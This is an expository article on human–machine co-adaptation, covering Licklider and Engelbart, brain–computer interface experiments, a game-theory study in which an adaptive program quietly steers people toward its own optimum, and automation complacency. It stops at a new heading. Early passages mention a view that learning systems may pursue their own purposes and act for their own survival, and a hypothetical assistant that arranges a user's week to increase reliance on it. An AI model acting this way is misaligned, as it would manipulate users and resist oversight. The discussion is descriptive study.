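# Human–machine co-adaptation: how closely people and AI systems may become integrated, and whether the integrated tool gains capacities of its own

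## The question and the terms it needs

Human–machine co-adaptation is a process in which a user and a machine each change their behaviour in response to the other's changes. With most tools, only the user adapts. A carpenter's grip and swing improve over years of using the same hammer, but the hammer does not adapt to the carpenter. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off again above it, but it keeps following the same rule however often people override it. A current AI assistant can also change with use. It stores notes about the user and draws on them in later conversations, and its developer may use people's ratings and corrections to retrain the program that produces its answers. Meanwhile, the user learns which requests work and phrases them accordingly.

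The subject raises two questions. The first is how closely a machine's operation can mesh with its user's, and whether the user eventually stops noticing the machine. The second is what the machine can do by itself once it has become part of someone's daily work. Answering one does not settle the other. Spectacles are about as close to their wearer as a tool gets, but they do nothing once she takes them off. A chess program can beat every living person without a human partner or any history with its opponent. Machines that learn from their users are a harder case. The two answers might then be connected, because what such a machine can do alone may come from its earlier work with them.

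On one view, a tool that learns from daily use gains capacities that no longer depend on the user. Developers train each new version on records of the corrections users made and the suggestions they accepted. The new version needs fewer corrections, so people give it longer tasks and wider access to their files and accounts, which produces more informative records. If this cycle continues, the user's contribution shrinks towards nothing. Some who hold this view also expect that such a system would begin to pursue its own purposes and act to ensure its own survival.

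On the other view, the system remains a tool however much it learns. Its skill comes from human work. People choose what it works on, judge the results, and supply the electricity, chips and repairs. Wider use makes the system more dependent on people, because a larger system needs more of all these. On this account, people have long built machines, such as dishwashers, to do jobs unaided, and doing a job unaided doesn't give a machine a stake in the outcome.

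### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than the personal computer. In March 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave it its best-known name, "man-computer symbiosis". He later became the first director of the computing office that the US Advanced Research Projects Agency founded in 1962. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) recounts that he emphasized time-sharing there, which lets many people use one computer at once.

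*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took its central term from biology. A certain insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped for a similar relationship between people and computers, with "very close coupling". Coupling means a continuing two-way causal link in which each side's next step depends on the other's last one. The computers of 1960 offered very little of it. Licklider imagined a commander who wanted a computer's help in a battle. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and a week later receive a sheet of numbers twenty feet long. The computer would account for only five minutes and 47 seconds of the delay, but the battle would be over by the time the results arrived.

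Licklider also tried to find out how much time a partnership might save. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own working hours, and he concluded that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject and admitted that the sampling was inadequate, so the figure is an illustration at best. His proposed division of labour still follows from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

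Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. In what the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies all the initiative, and the machine only extends the operator's reach or sharpens their sight. In a large computer-centred control system, people can instead end up helping the machine, because the designers set out to automate everything, fell short, and left the operators with whatever the machine could not do.

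Licklider did not expect the partnership to be the last stage. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that the forecast rules out very little. He also hedged about who would be in charge, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". The 1960 paper therefore raises both the question of how closely people and machines may become integrated and the question of whether machines may gain capacities of their own.

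Licklider said less about how a machine might learn from its user. He expected the operator to adapt by learning a style of handwriting the computer could read. For adaptation by the machine, he pointed to self-organising programs that might one day devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, but he conceded that these had so far been demonstrated only in principle.

Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, made mutual change the main subject of *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. He proposed to improve a whole system, consisting of a person and the artifacts, language and methods that person is trained to use. Engelbart used "training" for what the person undergoes, whereas in present-day AI the word refers to the machine. The Doug Engelbart Institute illustrates the idea with the people of the Kalahari Desert, whose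 system suits their surroundings very well and differs from the one that developed in medieval Europe.

In the second part of *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart used an imaginary typewriter to show how a change in one component spreads to the rest. The typewriter has a hand-held stylus. When the user runs the stylus over a line in an old draft, the machine types the line again, so the user can build a new draft from pieces of earlier ones. At first this only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange text easily can also write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards, and can then keep more elaborate files and adopt methods of working that would have been too laborious before. Engelbart and his colleagues also tried the opposite change by writing with a pencil tied to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. He suspected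 that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and so developed a different kind of commerce and government.

He called this loop regenerative. Better tools help people form better concepts and procedures, which help them organise more powerful ways of using and building tools. This was partly why he recommended that the research begin with computer programmers, since researchers who built aids for programmers would be building them for themselves. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, he asked for explicit attention to "the co-evolution of the Tool System and the Human System".

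Engelbart held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the combined system of person and artifact. People carry out some processes alone and artifacts execute others without human intervention, but most serious intellectual work combines the two. In a fictional demonstration later in his report, researchers who call their computer the "clerk" used to put tags and links into their notes to help the computer navigate them. Now the computer adds such links to help the people, and the researchers' spokesman says the roles "have reversed a little". Another of their programs analyzes a record of how people built an argument and identifies the steps that contributed most, and the group uses the results to improve its methods. People still decide what to change, but the demonstration is an early picture of improvement based on records of use.

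*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of this literature, treats Licklider and Engelbart as the founders of rival traditions, with the computer as a colleague in Licklider's and a tool in Engelbart's. The rivalry is real among their successors, but it fits the original texts less well. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom Tong places in Engelbart's line, rejects talk of machine teammates and wants designers to build "supertools". Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, but Licklider left the goals to people and gave the computer a clearly secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart's clerk also does more than a passive instrument would.

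Shneiderman's other proposal is more useful here. As Tong reports it, he treats human control and computer automation as separate scales, so a machine can do a great deal alone while its user keeps full control over the result. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what the picture will be.

### How the machines work

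A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, the program picks a word or fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the program's parameters, which are numbers stored inside it, commonly billions of them.

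Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers run the model on existing text, compare its probabilities with the fragment that followed, and adjust each parameter slightly to make that fragment more probable. If the model gave the right fragment a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training lowers the average error over an enormous amount of text. Further stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

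An AI system can therefore seem to get to know a user through two different kinds of change. With a memory feature, the software saves notes about her and inserts them into the text the model processes in the next conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, and deleting the notes removes their effect on later conversations. Retraining changes the parameters, usually for everyone who uses the model, and she has no comparable way to remove her contribution.

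An AI agent is a model connected to software that can act. The user states a goal, such as finding and fixing the cause of a program's crashes. The model produces a command, the software runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text, which it uses to produce the next command. The cycle continues until the job is finished or some limit stops it. Licklider observed that instructions to computers specify courses of action, while instructions to people specify goals, a difference that agents have much reduced.

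A brain–computer interface lets a person control a device without using her hands or voice. Electrodes on the scalp, or surgically placed on or in the brain, record neural activity, and an algorithm called the decoder turns the signals into commands, such as cursor movements. The way the user turns an intention into those signals is called the encoder. If the cursor drifts to the left of where she meant it to go, she adjusts what she does, and the software may refit the decoder to her signals at the same time. Coupling depends on how far each side responds to the other, so a device inside the skull is not necessarily more tightly coupled to its user than a program on her desktop computer.

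### Independence in tasks, goals and upkeep

People who argue about whether a tool could come to act without its users often shift between different meanings of independence. A system has task independence if it can do a task well without its user's contribution. Licklider cited a modest early example, Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 computer, which proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. The program needed no help with the proofs, but it still depended on a person wanting the theorems proved.

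A system has goal independence when it pursues ends that neither its user nor its developer set. A scheduling assistant would qualify if it steadily arranged its user's week so that she had to consult it more often, although she had not asked for this and its developer had not trained it to increase use. If the assistant did this because its developer had rewarded frequent use during training, it would be serving the developer's end at the user's expense. This might be just as bad for her, but it would not be goal independence.

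Self-maintenance is the ability of a system to keep itself existing and working by its own activity, as a bacterium does when it takes in nutrients and repairs its membrane. A robot vacuum cleaner does a little of this when it drives back to its dock to recharge, but people still make the dock, pay for the electricity and replace the battery when it wears out. Evidence that a system has become independent in one of these respects is not, by itself, evidence that it has become independent in another. The vacuum cleaner keeps itself charged but has no goal beyond the clean floor its makers intended, and Gelernter's program could prove a theorem unaided but could do nothing about a blown valve.

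## Co-adaptation: when the user and the machine both learn

Only the user adapts when the tool is a hammer, but sometimes only the machine adapts, as when a dictation program adjusts to a new speaker's accent while she goes on talking as before. This would become co-adaptation if she noticed that the program handled short phrases better and started using them, and the program then adjusted to her new way of speaking.

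Co-adaptation requires that the user's adjustments depend on the machine's, and the machine's on the user's. Changing over the same period is not enough. If a woman practises with a muscle-controlled cursor during a month in which the manufacturer happens to release better software, she and the device both improve, but neither improves because of the other.

### Working out which side learned

Better performance does not show whether the user, the machine or both have learned. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, distinguish four possibilities for a brain–computer interface in which both sides are free to change. The decoder may adapt while the user does not, or the user may learn to work with a decoder that hardly changes. Both may change but do no better than if only one had. In the best case, their changes build on each other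 to produce a result that neither could have reached alone. Some earlier experiments hinted at this last possibility, but Merel and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the third, in which one side's learning was unnecessary.

One way to separate the user's learning from the decoder's is to pair the old version of one with the new version of the other. Suppose a user hits ten targets a minute in her first week and twenty in her fourth. If she still hits twenty when researchers give her back the first week's decoder, the decoder's changes contributed nothing. If she drops to ten with the old decoder, and her first-week signals also do badly with the new one, then she and the decoder have adapted to each other. But researchers have only recordings of her first-week signals, which don't change in response to the cursor as a live user's would.

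*X2T* (2022) reports a test of this kind on a typing interface that turns a user's input signals into text and learns from the user's feedback during typing. The adaptive program performed worse when it was trained and evaluated on inputs from people using the default interface than on inputs from people using the adaptive program itself. If people had behaved the same way with both interfaces, the source of the inputs would have made no difference. They had evidently changed their input to suit the adaptive program, and the change improved the results.

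### Whether two learners can beat one

Merel and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a user and a decoder that both learn cannot do better than if only one of them learned. They treat the user and the decoder as two halves of a single optimisation problem.

At each moment *t* the user intends something, such as a cursor position, *x*ₜ. Her nervous system turns the intention into recorded signals:

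*y*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ + noise

The matrix *A* is the encoder. It specifies how strongly each signal varies with each part of the intention. The decoder works in the other direction and estimates what she intended:

*x̂*ₜ = *F* *y*ₜ + *G* *x̂*ₜ₋₁

*F* holds the weights for the current signals, and *G* holds the weights for the previous estimate, which keep the cursor from jumping with every burst of noise. This is a simplified form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The error to be minimised is the average of |*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ|², the squared distance between the decoder's output and what the user intended.

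If this were the only objective, the user could best meet it by making her signals infinitely strong to drown out the noise, which real neurons cannot do. Merel and colleagues therefore add a penalty for strong signals. The penalty also discourages activity patterns far from those the user's neurons produce naturally, because earlier studies suggest that people have trouble learning such patterns.

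In co-adaptation, the user and the software take turns: the user improves *A* for the current decoder, then the software improves *F* and *G* for the new *A*. Whatever pair of encoder and decoder they end at, the best possible pair has, by definition, a penalised error at least as low. Engineers could therefore compute the best pair in advance, install its decoder, and keep it fixed while the user learns the matching encoder. The main result is that co-adaptation may equal the penalised error of this approach but cannot beat it.

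Merel and colleagues tested the idea on able-bodied people with a simulated implant. A motion-capture system followed each person's movements, and a computer converted them into the activity of artificial neurons, so the researchers knew exactly which signals were noisy. Most people steer a cursor horizontally by moving both hands left or right together. The researchers put more noise into the signals from these natural movements and less into those from other movements, such as changing the distance between the hands. They compared a decoder fitted to the natural movements with one they had computed in advance. In nearly every comparison, people reached targets faster with the computed decoder, and their estimated encoders resembled those that were best according to the theory. The exceptions included two participants in one condition who happened to use mainly one hand from the start. This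 already varied the distance between their hands, so the computed decoder offered little further benefit.

The experiment shows that people can learn an unnatural decoder and benefit from it, but neither of these decoders adapted during use. Because the experiment did not compare a good fixed decoder with one that learns alongside its user, the claim that co-adaptation cannot do better is supported only by the mathematics.

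The mathematics rests on assumptions that often fail. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair may be too hard to compute, and that the engineers may not know what the user is trying to achieve or which encoders she can learn. Not knowing the user's goal is probably the most common problem. A user who tires easily may prefer a less accurate cursor that takes less effort, and a decoder computed for accuracy alone would then be wrong for her. Merel and colleagues reply that the same ignorance makes an adaptive decoder hard to tune. That is true, but an adaptive decoder has a chance to correct a bad guess, whereas engineers choose a fixed decoder once, before the user has started.

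The model also describes a steady state, in which the properties of the noise do not change. The signals from implanted electrodes shift over days and months, so the best decoder in March may be a poor one by June. The result also does not cover the time it takes to reach that state. A user who cannot yet control the cursor gets little useful feedback, and an adaptive decoder may give her rough control within minutes. The theorem is best read as a warning against assuming that a machine that learns must be better than one that does not.

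### A game with conflicting goals

In Merel and colleagues' model the user and the decoder minimise the same error. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the two sides have different goals. They ran three online experiments with 20 people in each. A participant moved a mouse or finger sideways to set a number *h*, between −1 at the left edge of the window and 1 at the right. A program set a second number, *m*, which the participant could not see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. The two costs were:

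human's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*²

The human's cost is lowest, at zero, when *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7. The machine's is lowest when *h* and *m* are both zero. Each side controls only one of the two numbers, so neither can reach its lowest cost on its own.

Suppose first that each side treats the other's number as fixed. The machine's cost is lowest where its rate of change with *m* is zero, which gives *m* = *h*. The same calculation for the human gives *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Both equations hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, which is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number.

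Now suppose that the machine copies *h* instantly, so the participant's movements set both numbers. Putting *m* = *h* into her cost gives 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. The point *h* = *m* = 0.2 is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, meaning that she acts first and the machine gives its best response. She can find it without knowing any of this, by watching the bar and moving to where it is shortest.

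The table lists these outcomes and the two others the experiments tested. The costs come from putting the two numbers into the formulas above.

| Predicted outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's response | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
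| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the program repeatedly moved *m* some fraction of the way towards *h*. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven fractions, from zero to one. At zero, the program held *m* at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At one, it copied *h* at every step, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium. Fast adaptation by the machine favoured the human, because a person can steer a machine that always responds at once and in the same way. The human's predicted cost drops from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's stays the same.

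In the second experiment the program also measured how people responded to it. It played pairs of trials under rules that differed only by a constant, checked how far *h* moved when *m* shifted, and adopted the rule that would do best against that response. People then adjusted to the new rule, and the program measured them again. Over ten rounds the rules moved towards the equilibrium in which each side correctly predicts the other's response. This shift also favoured the human and disadvantaged the machine, although the change in the positions people chose was not statistically significant.

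The third program learned by adjusting its policy, the rule that set *m* for any given *h*. It used the rule *m* = *Lh*, tried two slightly different values of *L* in successive trials, and shifted *L* in whichever direction had lowered its own cost. Under this rule, the human's cost contains the term (2/15 − 22*L*/75)*h*. At the starting value, *L* = 1, this term lowers her cost as she moves to the right, and her best position is 0.2. At *L* = 5/11 the term disappears and her best position is zero, where the machine's cost is lowest. The program could find this value without knowing her cost function, because it only had to compare its own costs under different rules.

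By the last round people had moved significantly away from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, though the value of *L* had not fully reached the predicted one. The machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its minimum, but with 20 people that is weak evidence that the two were equal. People were still choosing well given what the bar showed them, and they lost because a hidden rule determined what it would show.

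At the predicted end points, the human's cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 over the third experiment, but it stays well below her cost of 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, where the machine does not respond to her. A machine that adapts to reduce its own cost can therefore leave its user better off than an unresponsive one, and she may have no reason to complain even as it steers her. The researchers wrote the machine's cost function, so this is not goal independence.

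The setting was extremely simple. The participant and the program each controlled one number, the goal was assigned, and a session lasted 10 to 14 minutes. In principle, a participant could have realized that the program was learning from her and deliberately misled it. The program could then have learned to allow for that, and so on indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this escalation. People who use a device every day have more time to notice what it is doing, but no researcher has written down their goals, so it is harder to tell whether they are losing.

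### Muscle signals and a moving target

Samuel Burden, one of the three researchers behind the game, also helped supervise an experiment on a working interface. Madduri (2024) describes it in detail in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, and she and her colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Amy Orsborn, a senior member of the team, told the university's news service that earlier design of such interfaces was "always ad hoc" (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). The US National Science Foundation and the research arm of Meta Reality Labs funded the work. Meta has a commercial interest in the field because it makes a wristband that reads muscle signals.

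Fourteen people without motor disorders wore a sheet of 64 electrodes on the forearm and used their muscle activity to make a cursor follow a target around a screen. The decoder was a table of weights, *D*, that converted the 64 signals into a horizontal and a vertical cursor speed. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated the weights *D*\* that would have worked best over the preceding stretch. It did this by minimising

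(error in cursor velocity)² + λ × (size of *D*)²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The software then blended the result with the old weights:

new *D* = α × old *D* + (1 − α) × *D*\*

The decoder changed slowly with α at 0.75 and fast with α at 0.25. Madduri tested both speeds with two values of λ and two sets of random starting weights. Each participant did all eight combinations twice, in five-minute trials. Because the starting weights were random, Madduri warned participants that they might not be able to control the cursor at first.

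Control improved within trials from either set of starting weights. The relation between muscle activity and intended direction also changed in all fourteen participants between the first and last 30 seconds, which suggests that both the people and the decoder were adapting. Participants tracked better with the slow decoder than with the fast one throughout the trial. Their estimated encoders also changed less with the fast decoder. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have adapted too quickly for its users to match it.

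This looks like the reverse of what Chasnov and colleagues found, since in their first experiment a fast machine helped the human. But their fast program, though it changed its number constantly, always followed the same rule, *m* = *h*, which people could learn to exploit. The muscle interface changed the rule linking muscle to cursor every 20 seconds. So a close fit between user and machine seems to need responses that are quick but also consistent enough to learn. How quickly the rule can safely change may depend on the user. Madduri notes that several high-performing decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly, and she suspects that the experienced people who use them learn at a different rate from her novices.

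The penalty on large weights had a subtler effect. When λ was high, the same muscle activity moved the cursor less, so people put more effort into their signals and tracked just as accurately. A designer can therefore shift work from the device to the person without changing tracking accuracy, the score by which most people would judge the interface. Burden told Gillam that this kind of influence could be useful in rehabilitation, where a therapist wants to bring out muscle activity that is hard to ask for in words. For someone who tires quickly, the extra effort would be a drawback that the accuracy score would not show.

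When the decoder made the cursor more sensitive, some people relaxed and kept the same speed, others kept up their effort and went faster, and the rest did some of each. The users had preferences that the designers' formula left out, a difficulty Merel and colleagues had foreseen.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, raises a technical objection that applies to the way Madduri and her colleagues estimated encoders. Nobody can directly observe how a user turns what she sees into muscle activity. Researchers infer it by recording the target and cursor positions along with the muscle signals, then finding the straight-line relation that best connects them over a stretch of data. But the decoder affects which positions occur in that stretch. Suppose a user tenses her arm hard when the cursor is far from the target and barely at all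 when it is near. A better decoder will keep the cursor near, so the fitted relation will become flatter and she will appear to have adapted, although she is following the same rule as before.

Waggoner's formal proof is narrower than this. He constructs two users, one who never changes and one whose responses vary over time, and shows that the fitting procedure gives the same estimate for both. The second user's variations cancel out within each stretch of data, so they resemble jitter more than learning. The proof does not cover the unchanging user who seems to learn. That case arises when a straight line describes her behaviour poorly, as it may well do. The objection is strongest against detailed claims about what users are trying to minimise. To address it, Waggoner recommends making small random changes to the decoder and observing how users respond, and running longer experiments without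 repeatedly resetting the decoder.

The objection does not apply to some of Madduri's evidence that users learned. Participants made smaller errors in the second half of the session than in the first, under the same set of decoder conditions. The decoder started every trial from random weights, so it kept nothing from earlier trials, and the improvement must have come from the participants. Part of it may have been practice at following a moving target, unrelated to this interface.

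### One man's interface at home

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed one man for nearly two years. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It had left him paralysed, and his speech was so impaired that he depended on expert interpreters or a head-operated mouse to communicate, at six or seven words a minute. In 2023, aged 45, he received four implants, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of the brain that controls speech.

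When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for the sounds of English, updated every 80 milliseconds, and language models turn these into words on a screen. At first, a member of the research team had to be present. From day 281 after the operation, his carers could connect the equipment themselves in about 20 minutes, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He used the system on 444 of 653 days, including 364 of the 397 days after that change. Over more than 3,800 hours of use, he produced 183,060 sentences, talked with family and friends, and kept a full-time job.

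The decoder kept adapting while he talked. Once he had spoken five or six sentences in a day, the software began to fine-tune the network on the new material, mixed with recordings from three earlier days. It set aside about a third of the new sentences as a test and kept an update only if it improved the results on them. He could also correct the text and rate each sentence. The researchers trained later decoders partly on the sentences he had confirmed as correct. By his strict ratings, the system got 53 per cent of sentences exactly right before any correction. He corrected another 13 per cent and judged 26 per cent mostly correct.

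He changed too. At first he tried to speak aloud, but he gradually switched to silent speech, making the facial movements without voicing the sounds, because it took less effort. Nobody had told him to. As he switched, his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute, but the decoder became somewhat less accurate. In test sessions where he repeated sentences from a screen, it got over 99 per cent of words right at 30.6 words a minute when he voiced them, and 96.5 per cent at 49.7 words a minute when he did not. Silent speech therefore still gave him about 48 correct words a minute instead of 30.

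This is the closest thing to everyday co-adaptation that a long study has recorded. The decoder clearly changed in response to the man, but it is less certain that he changed in response to the decoder. He said he used silent speech because it took less effort, so he might have preferred it with any decoder that could decode it. The decoder's background recalibration probably made the change easier, but the study had no frozen decoder to compare it with.

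On day 600 the researchers replaced the speech decoder with a different type of network, and accuracy did not drop, even temporarily. This suggests that the man had not learned to accommodate the old decoder's quirks, because if he had, the new one should have done worse at first. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the new network had trained on his earlier recordings and could have learned his habits from them. Card and colleagues relate the smooth change to the nature of the task. Someone steering a cursor corrects its path continuously, whereas a speaker attempts a sentence and sees the words come out. In this sense, the speech decoder was less tightly coupled to the man than a forearm-controlled cursor was to Madduri's participants, even though he had electrodes in his brain.

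The study had only one participant, and Card and colleagues acknowledge that people with other illnesses or implant sites may get different results. Over its course the man gained experience, changed his way of speaking and acquired correction tools, while the researchers fixed faults and improved the decoders. All of these changes may have contributed to the general rise in the share of correct sentences. Separating their effects would take more people, or periods in which the researchers held one side constant. The study also did not test Merel and colleagues' claim about fixed decoders, although the daily need for recalibration suggests that their steady-state assumption does not hold for long. Even perfect evidence of co-adaptation would not show that a device someone uses for most of his waking hours has become part of his mind.

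### How rarely anyone measures both sides

Research on neural interfaces can at least study both learners, because it continuously records the user's signals and the decoder's settings. Research on AI collaborators more generally has studied mutual adaptation much less. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on systems that adapt to people or help them work together. It classifies seven as having mutual adaptation, 20 as having adaptation in one direction only, and 23 as having a one-off design with no adaptation. Only 11 of the 50 observed people and machines over more than one episode.

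Moghaddam and Alipour chose the 50 works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these figures do not measure how common co-adaptation is in the literature or in the world. Some of the works are also benchmarks or theoretical papers with no users to follow. Still, the shortage of repeated observation is a serious gap. A single session with a person and a program can show one adjusting to the other. To find out whether each adjustment prompts the next, researchers have to observe the same person and system again after both have had time to change.

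## Reliance: how people change while automation is working

People adapt to a machine partly by doing less themselves. Someone who has used a translation program for a month may stop comparing its output with the original. This change is harder to notice than a new way of moving a cursor, because it doesn't affect the result until the program makes a mistake. Whether it is sensible to stop checking depends on how often the program makes mistakes and how serious the consequences are for the user.

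### Reliance, trust, complacency and automation bias

Reliance is easy to confuse with trust. Reliance is acting on a machine's output, or leaving a task to it, whether or not that is warranted. For example, a pharmacist whose machine fills and labels bottles relies on it whenever she hands out a bottle it filled. Trust is her expectation that it fills bottles correctly. She can distrust the machine and still rely on it if her hospital has no other way to fill 900 prescriptions a day.

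Complacency is checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. If the machine mislabels one bottle in 200 and she has stopped reading the labels, she is complacent, since the wrong drug can kill. Automation bias is letting the machine's output override or replace other evidence. She would show it if she noticed that the tablets were the wrong colour but gave them out because of a green tick on the screen. It can also be a failure to act. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes both forms among early users of aircraft autopilots. Some pilots accepted whatever the system did, and others failed to act unless it alerted them.

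Checking less is not always complacency. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the machine has made an error, *d* the chance that the check would find it, *L* the loss if the error got through, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through takes 50 minutes to repair. If the machine errs in 5 per cent of cases, each check saves two minutes on average and is worth making. At 1 per cent it saves only 24 seconds and is not. If the repair took 500 minutes, the check would be worth making at either rate.

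A missed malfunction does not by itself show that a person was complacent, because someone who checks as much as she should will still miss some. Some researchers nonetheless define complacency by its result. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for instance, define it as an inability to detect a malfunction.

### How a long run without failures withdraws attention

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs can be harder than the work that was automated.

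People tend to pay gradually less attention to automation while it is working. An operator may begin by checking every reading from a new controller. Each check takes time, and each one that finds no error gives her less reason to expect an error in the next. After 100 correct readings in a row, she can reasonably conclude that errors are uncommon, but she cannot tell how uncommon. If each reading has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is still a 37 per cent chance that 100 in a row will be correct.

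She starts to skip checks, and other work fills the time she saves, so returning to the old routine would mean giving up some of that work. Because she looks less often, she sees fewer of the failures, and the controller's record seems better to her than it is. She may also make the remaining checks without paying attention. Bainbridge observed that a common way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

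When a serious failure occurs, the operator is slow to notice it and knows little about the plant's current state. Bainbridge reported that people who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and her skill may also have faded. The article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, when the crew's reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.

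Bainbridge also drew on vigilance experiments, in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. She also pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

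People do not always come to rely more on automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Her paper, which draws on earlier studies and cases like this one, gives good reasons to expect attention to fall but does not measure how far.

### The experiments on constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice when the system failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

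When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and varying the reliability made no difference, so tedium alone does not explain the first result. People who had other things to do seem to have moved their attention away from a system that behaved steadily. This does not refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because failures have to be far more frequent in a laboratory session than they are in a well-run power station.

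Parasuraman and colleagues described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. By the stricter definition, the evidence is incomplete, because a participant with three tasks has to neglect something. She checks the automation too little only if a missed malfunction matters more than what she gains on the other tasks.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, later connected the problem to how much a machine does. It pooled the results of separate experiments and compared systems by their degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more of the work within a stage. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less to do as long as the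 system worked. When it failed they performed worse, and they understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Many current AI agents are well past that point, since they choose a command and also carry it out.

### A better machine and a worse checker

When a program improves, people may check it less carefully and lose much of the benefit. In an invented example, a program makes errors in 5 per cent of cases, and its users catch 80 per cent of them. In 10,000 cases it makes 500 errors, of which users catch 400 and miss 100. A new version makes errors in only 1 per cent of cases, but users have come to trust it and now catch just 30 per cent, so they miss 70 of its 100 errors. The program makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the number users miss has fallen by only 30 per cent. If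 they had kept catching 80 per cent, they would have missed only 20.

The rate of uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *s*), where *e* is the machine's error rate and *s* is the share of errors that people catch. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the new version's rate of uncaught errors cannot exceed the old 1.0 per cent, even if nobody checks. If its error rate had fallen only to 2 per cent, the same drop in checking would have raised uncaught errors to 1.4 per cent. A developer who reports only the program's accuracy would present either version as an improvement.

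The users may still have chosen well. The checking time they saved on 10,000 cases may be worth more than catching the 50 extra errors if the errors are trivial, but almost certainly not if each one is a misdiagnosis.

### Drivers who learn the timing of the reminder

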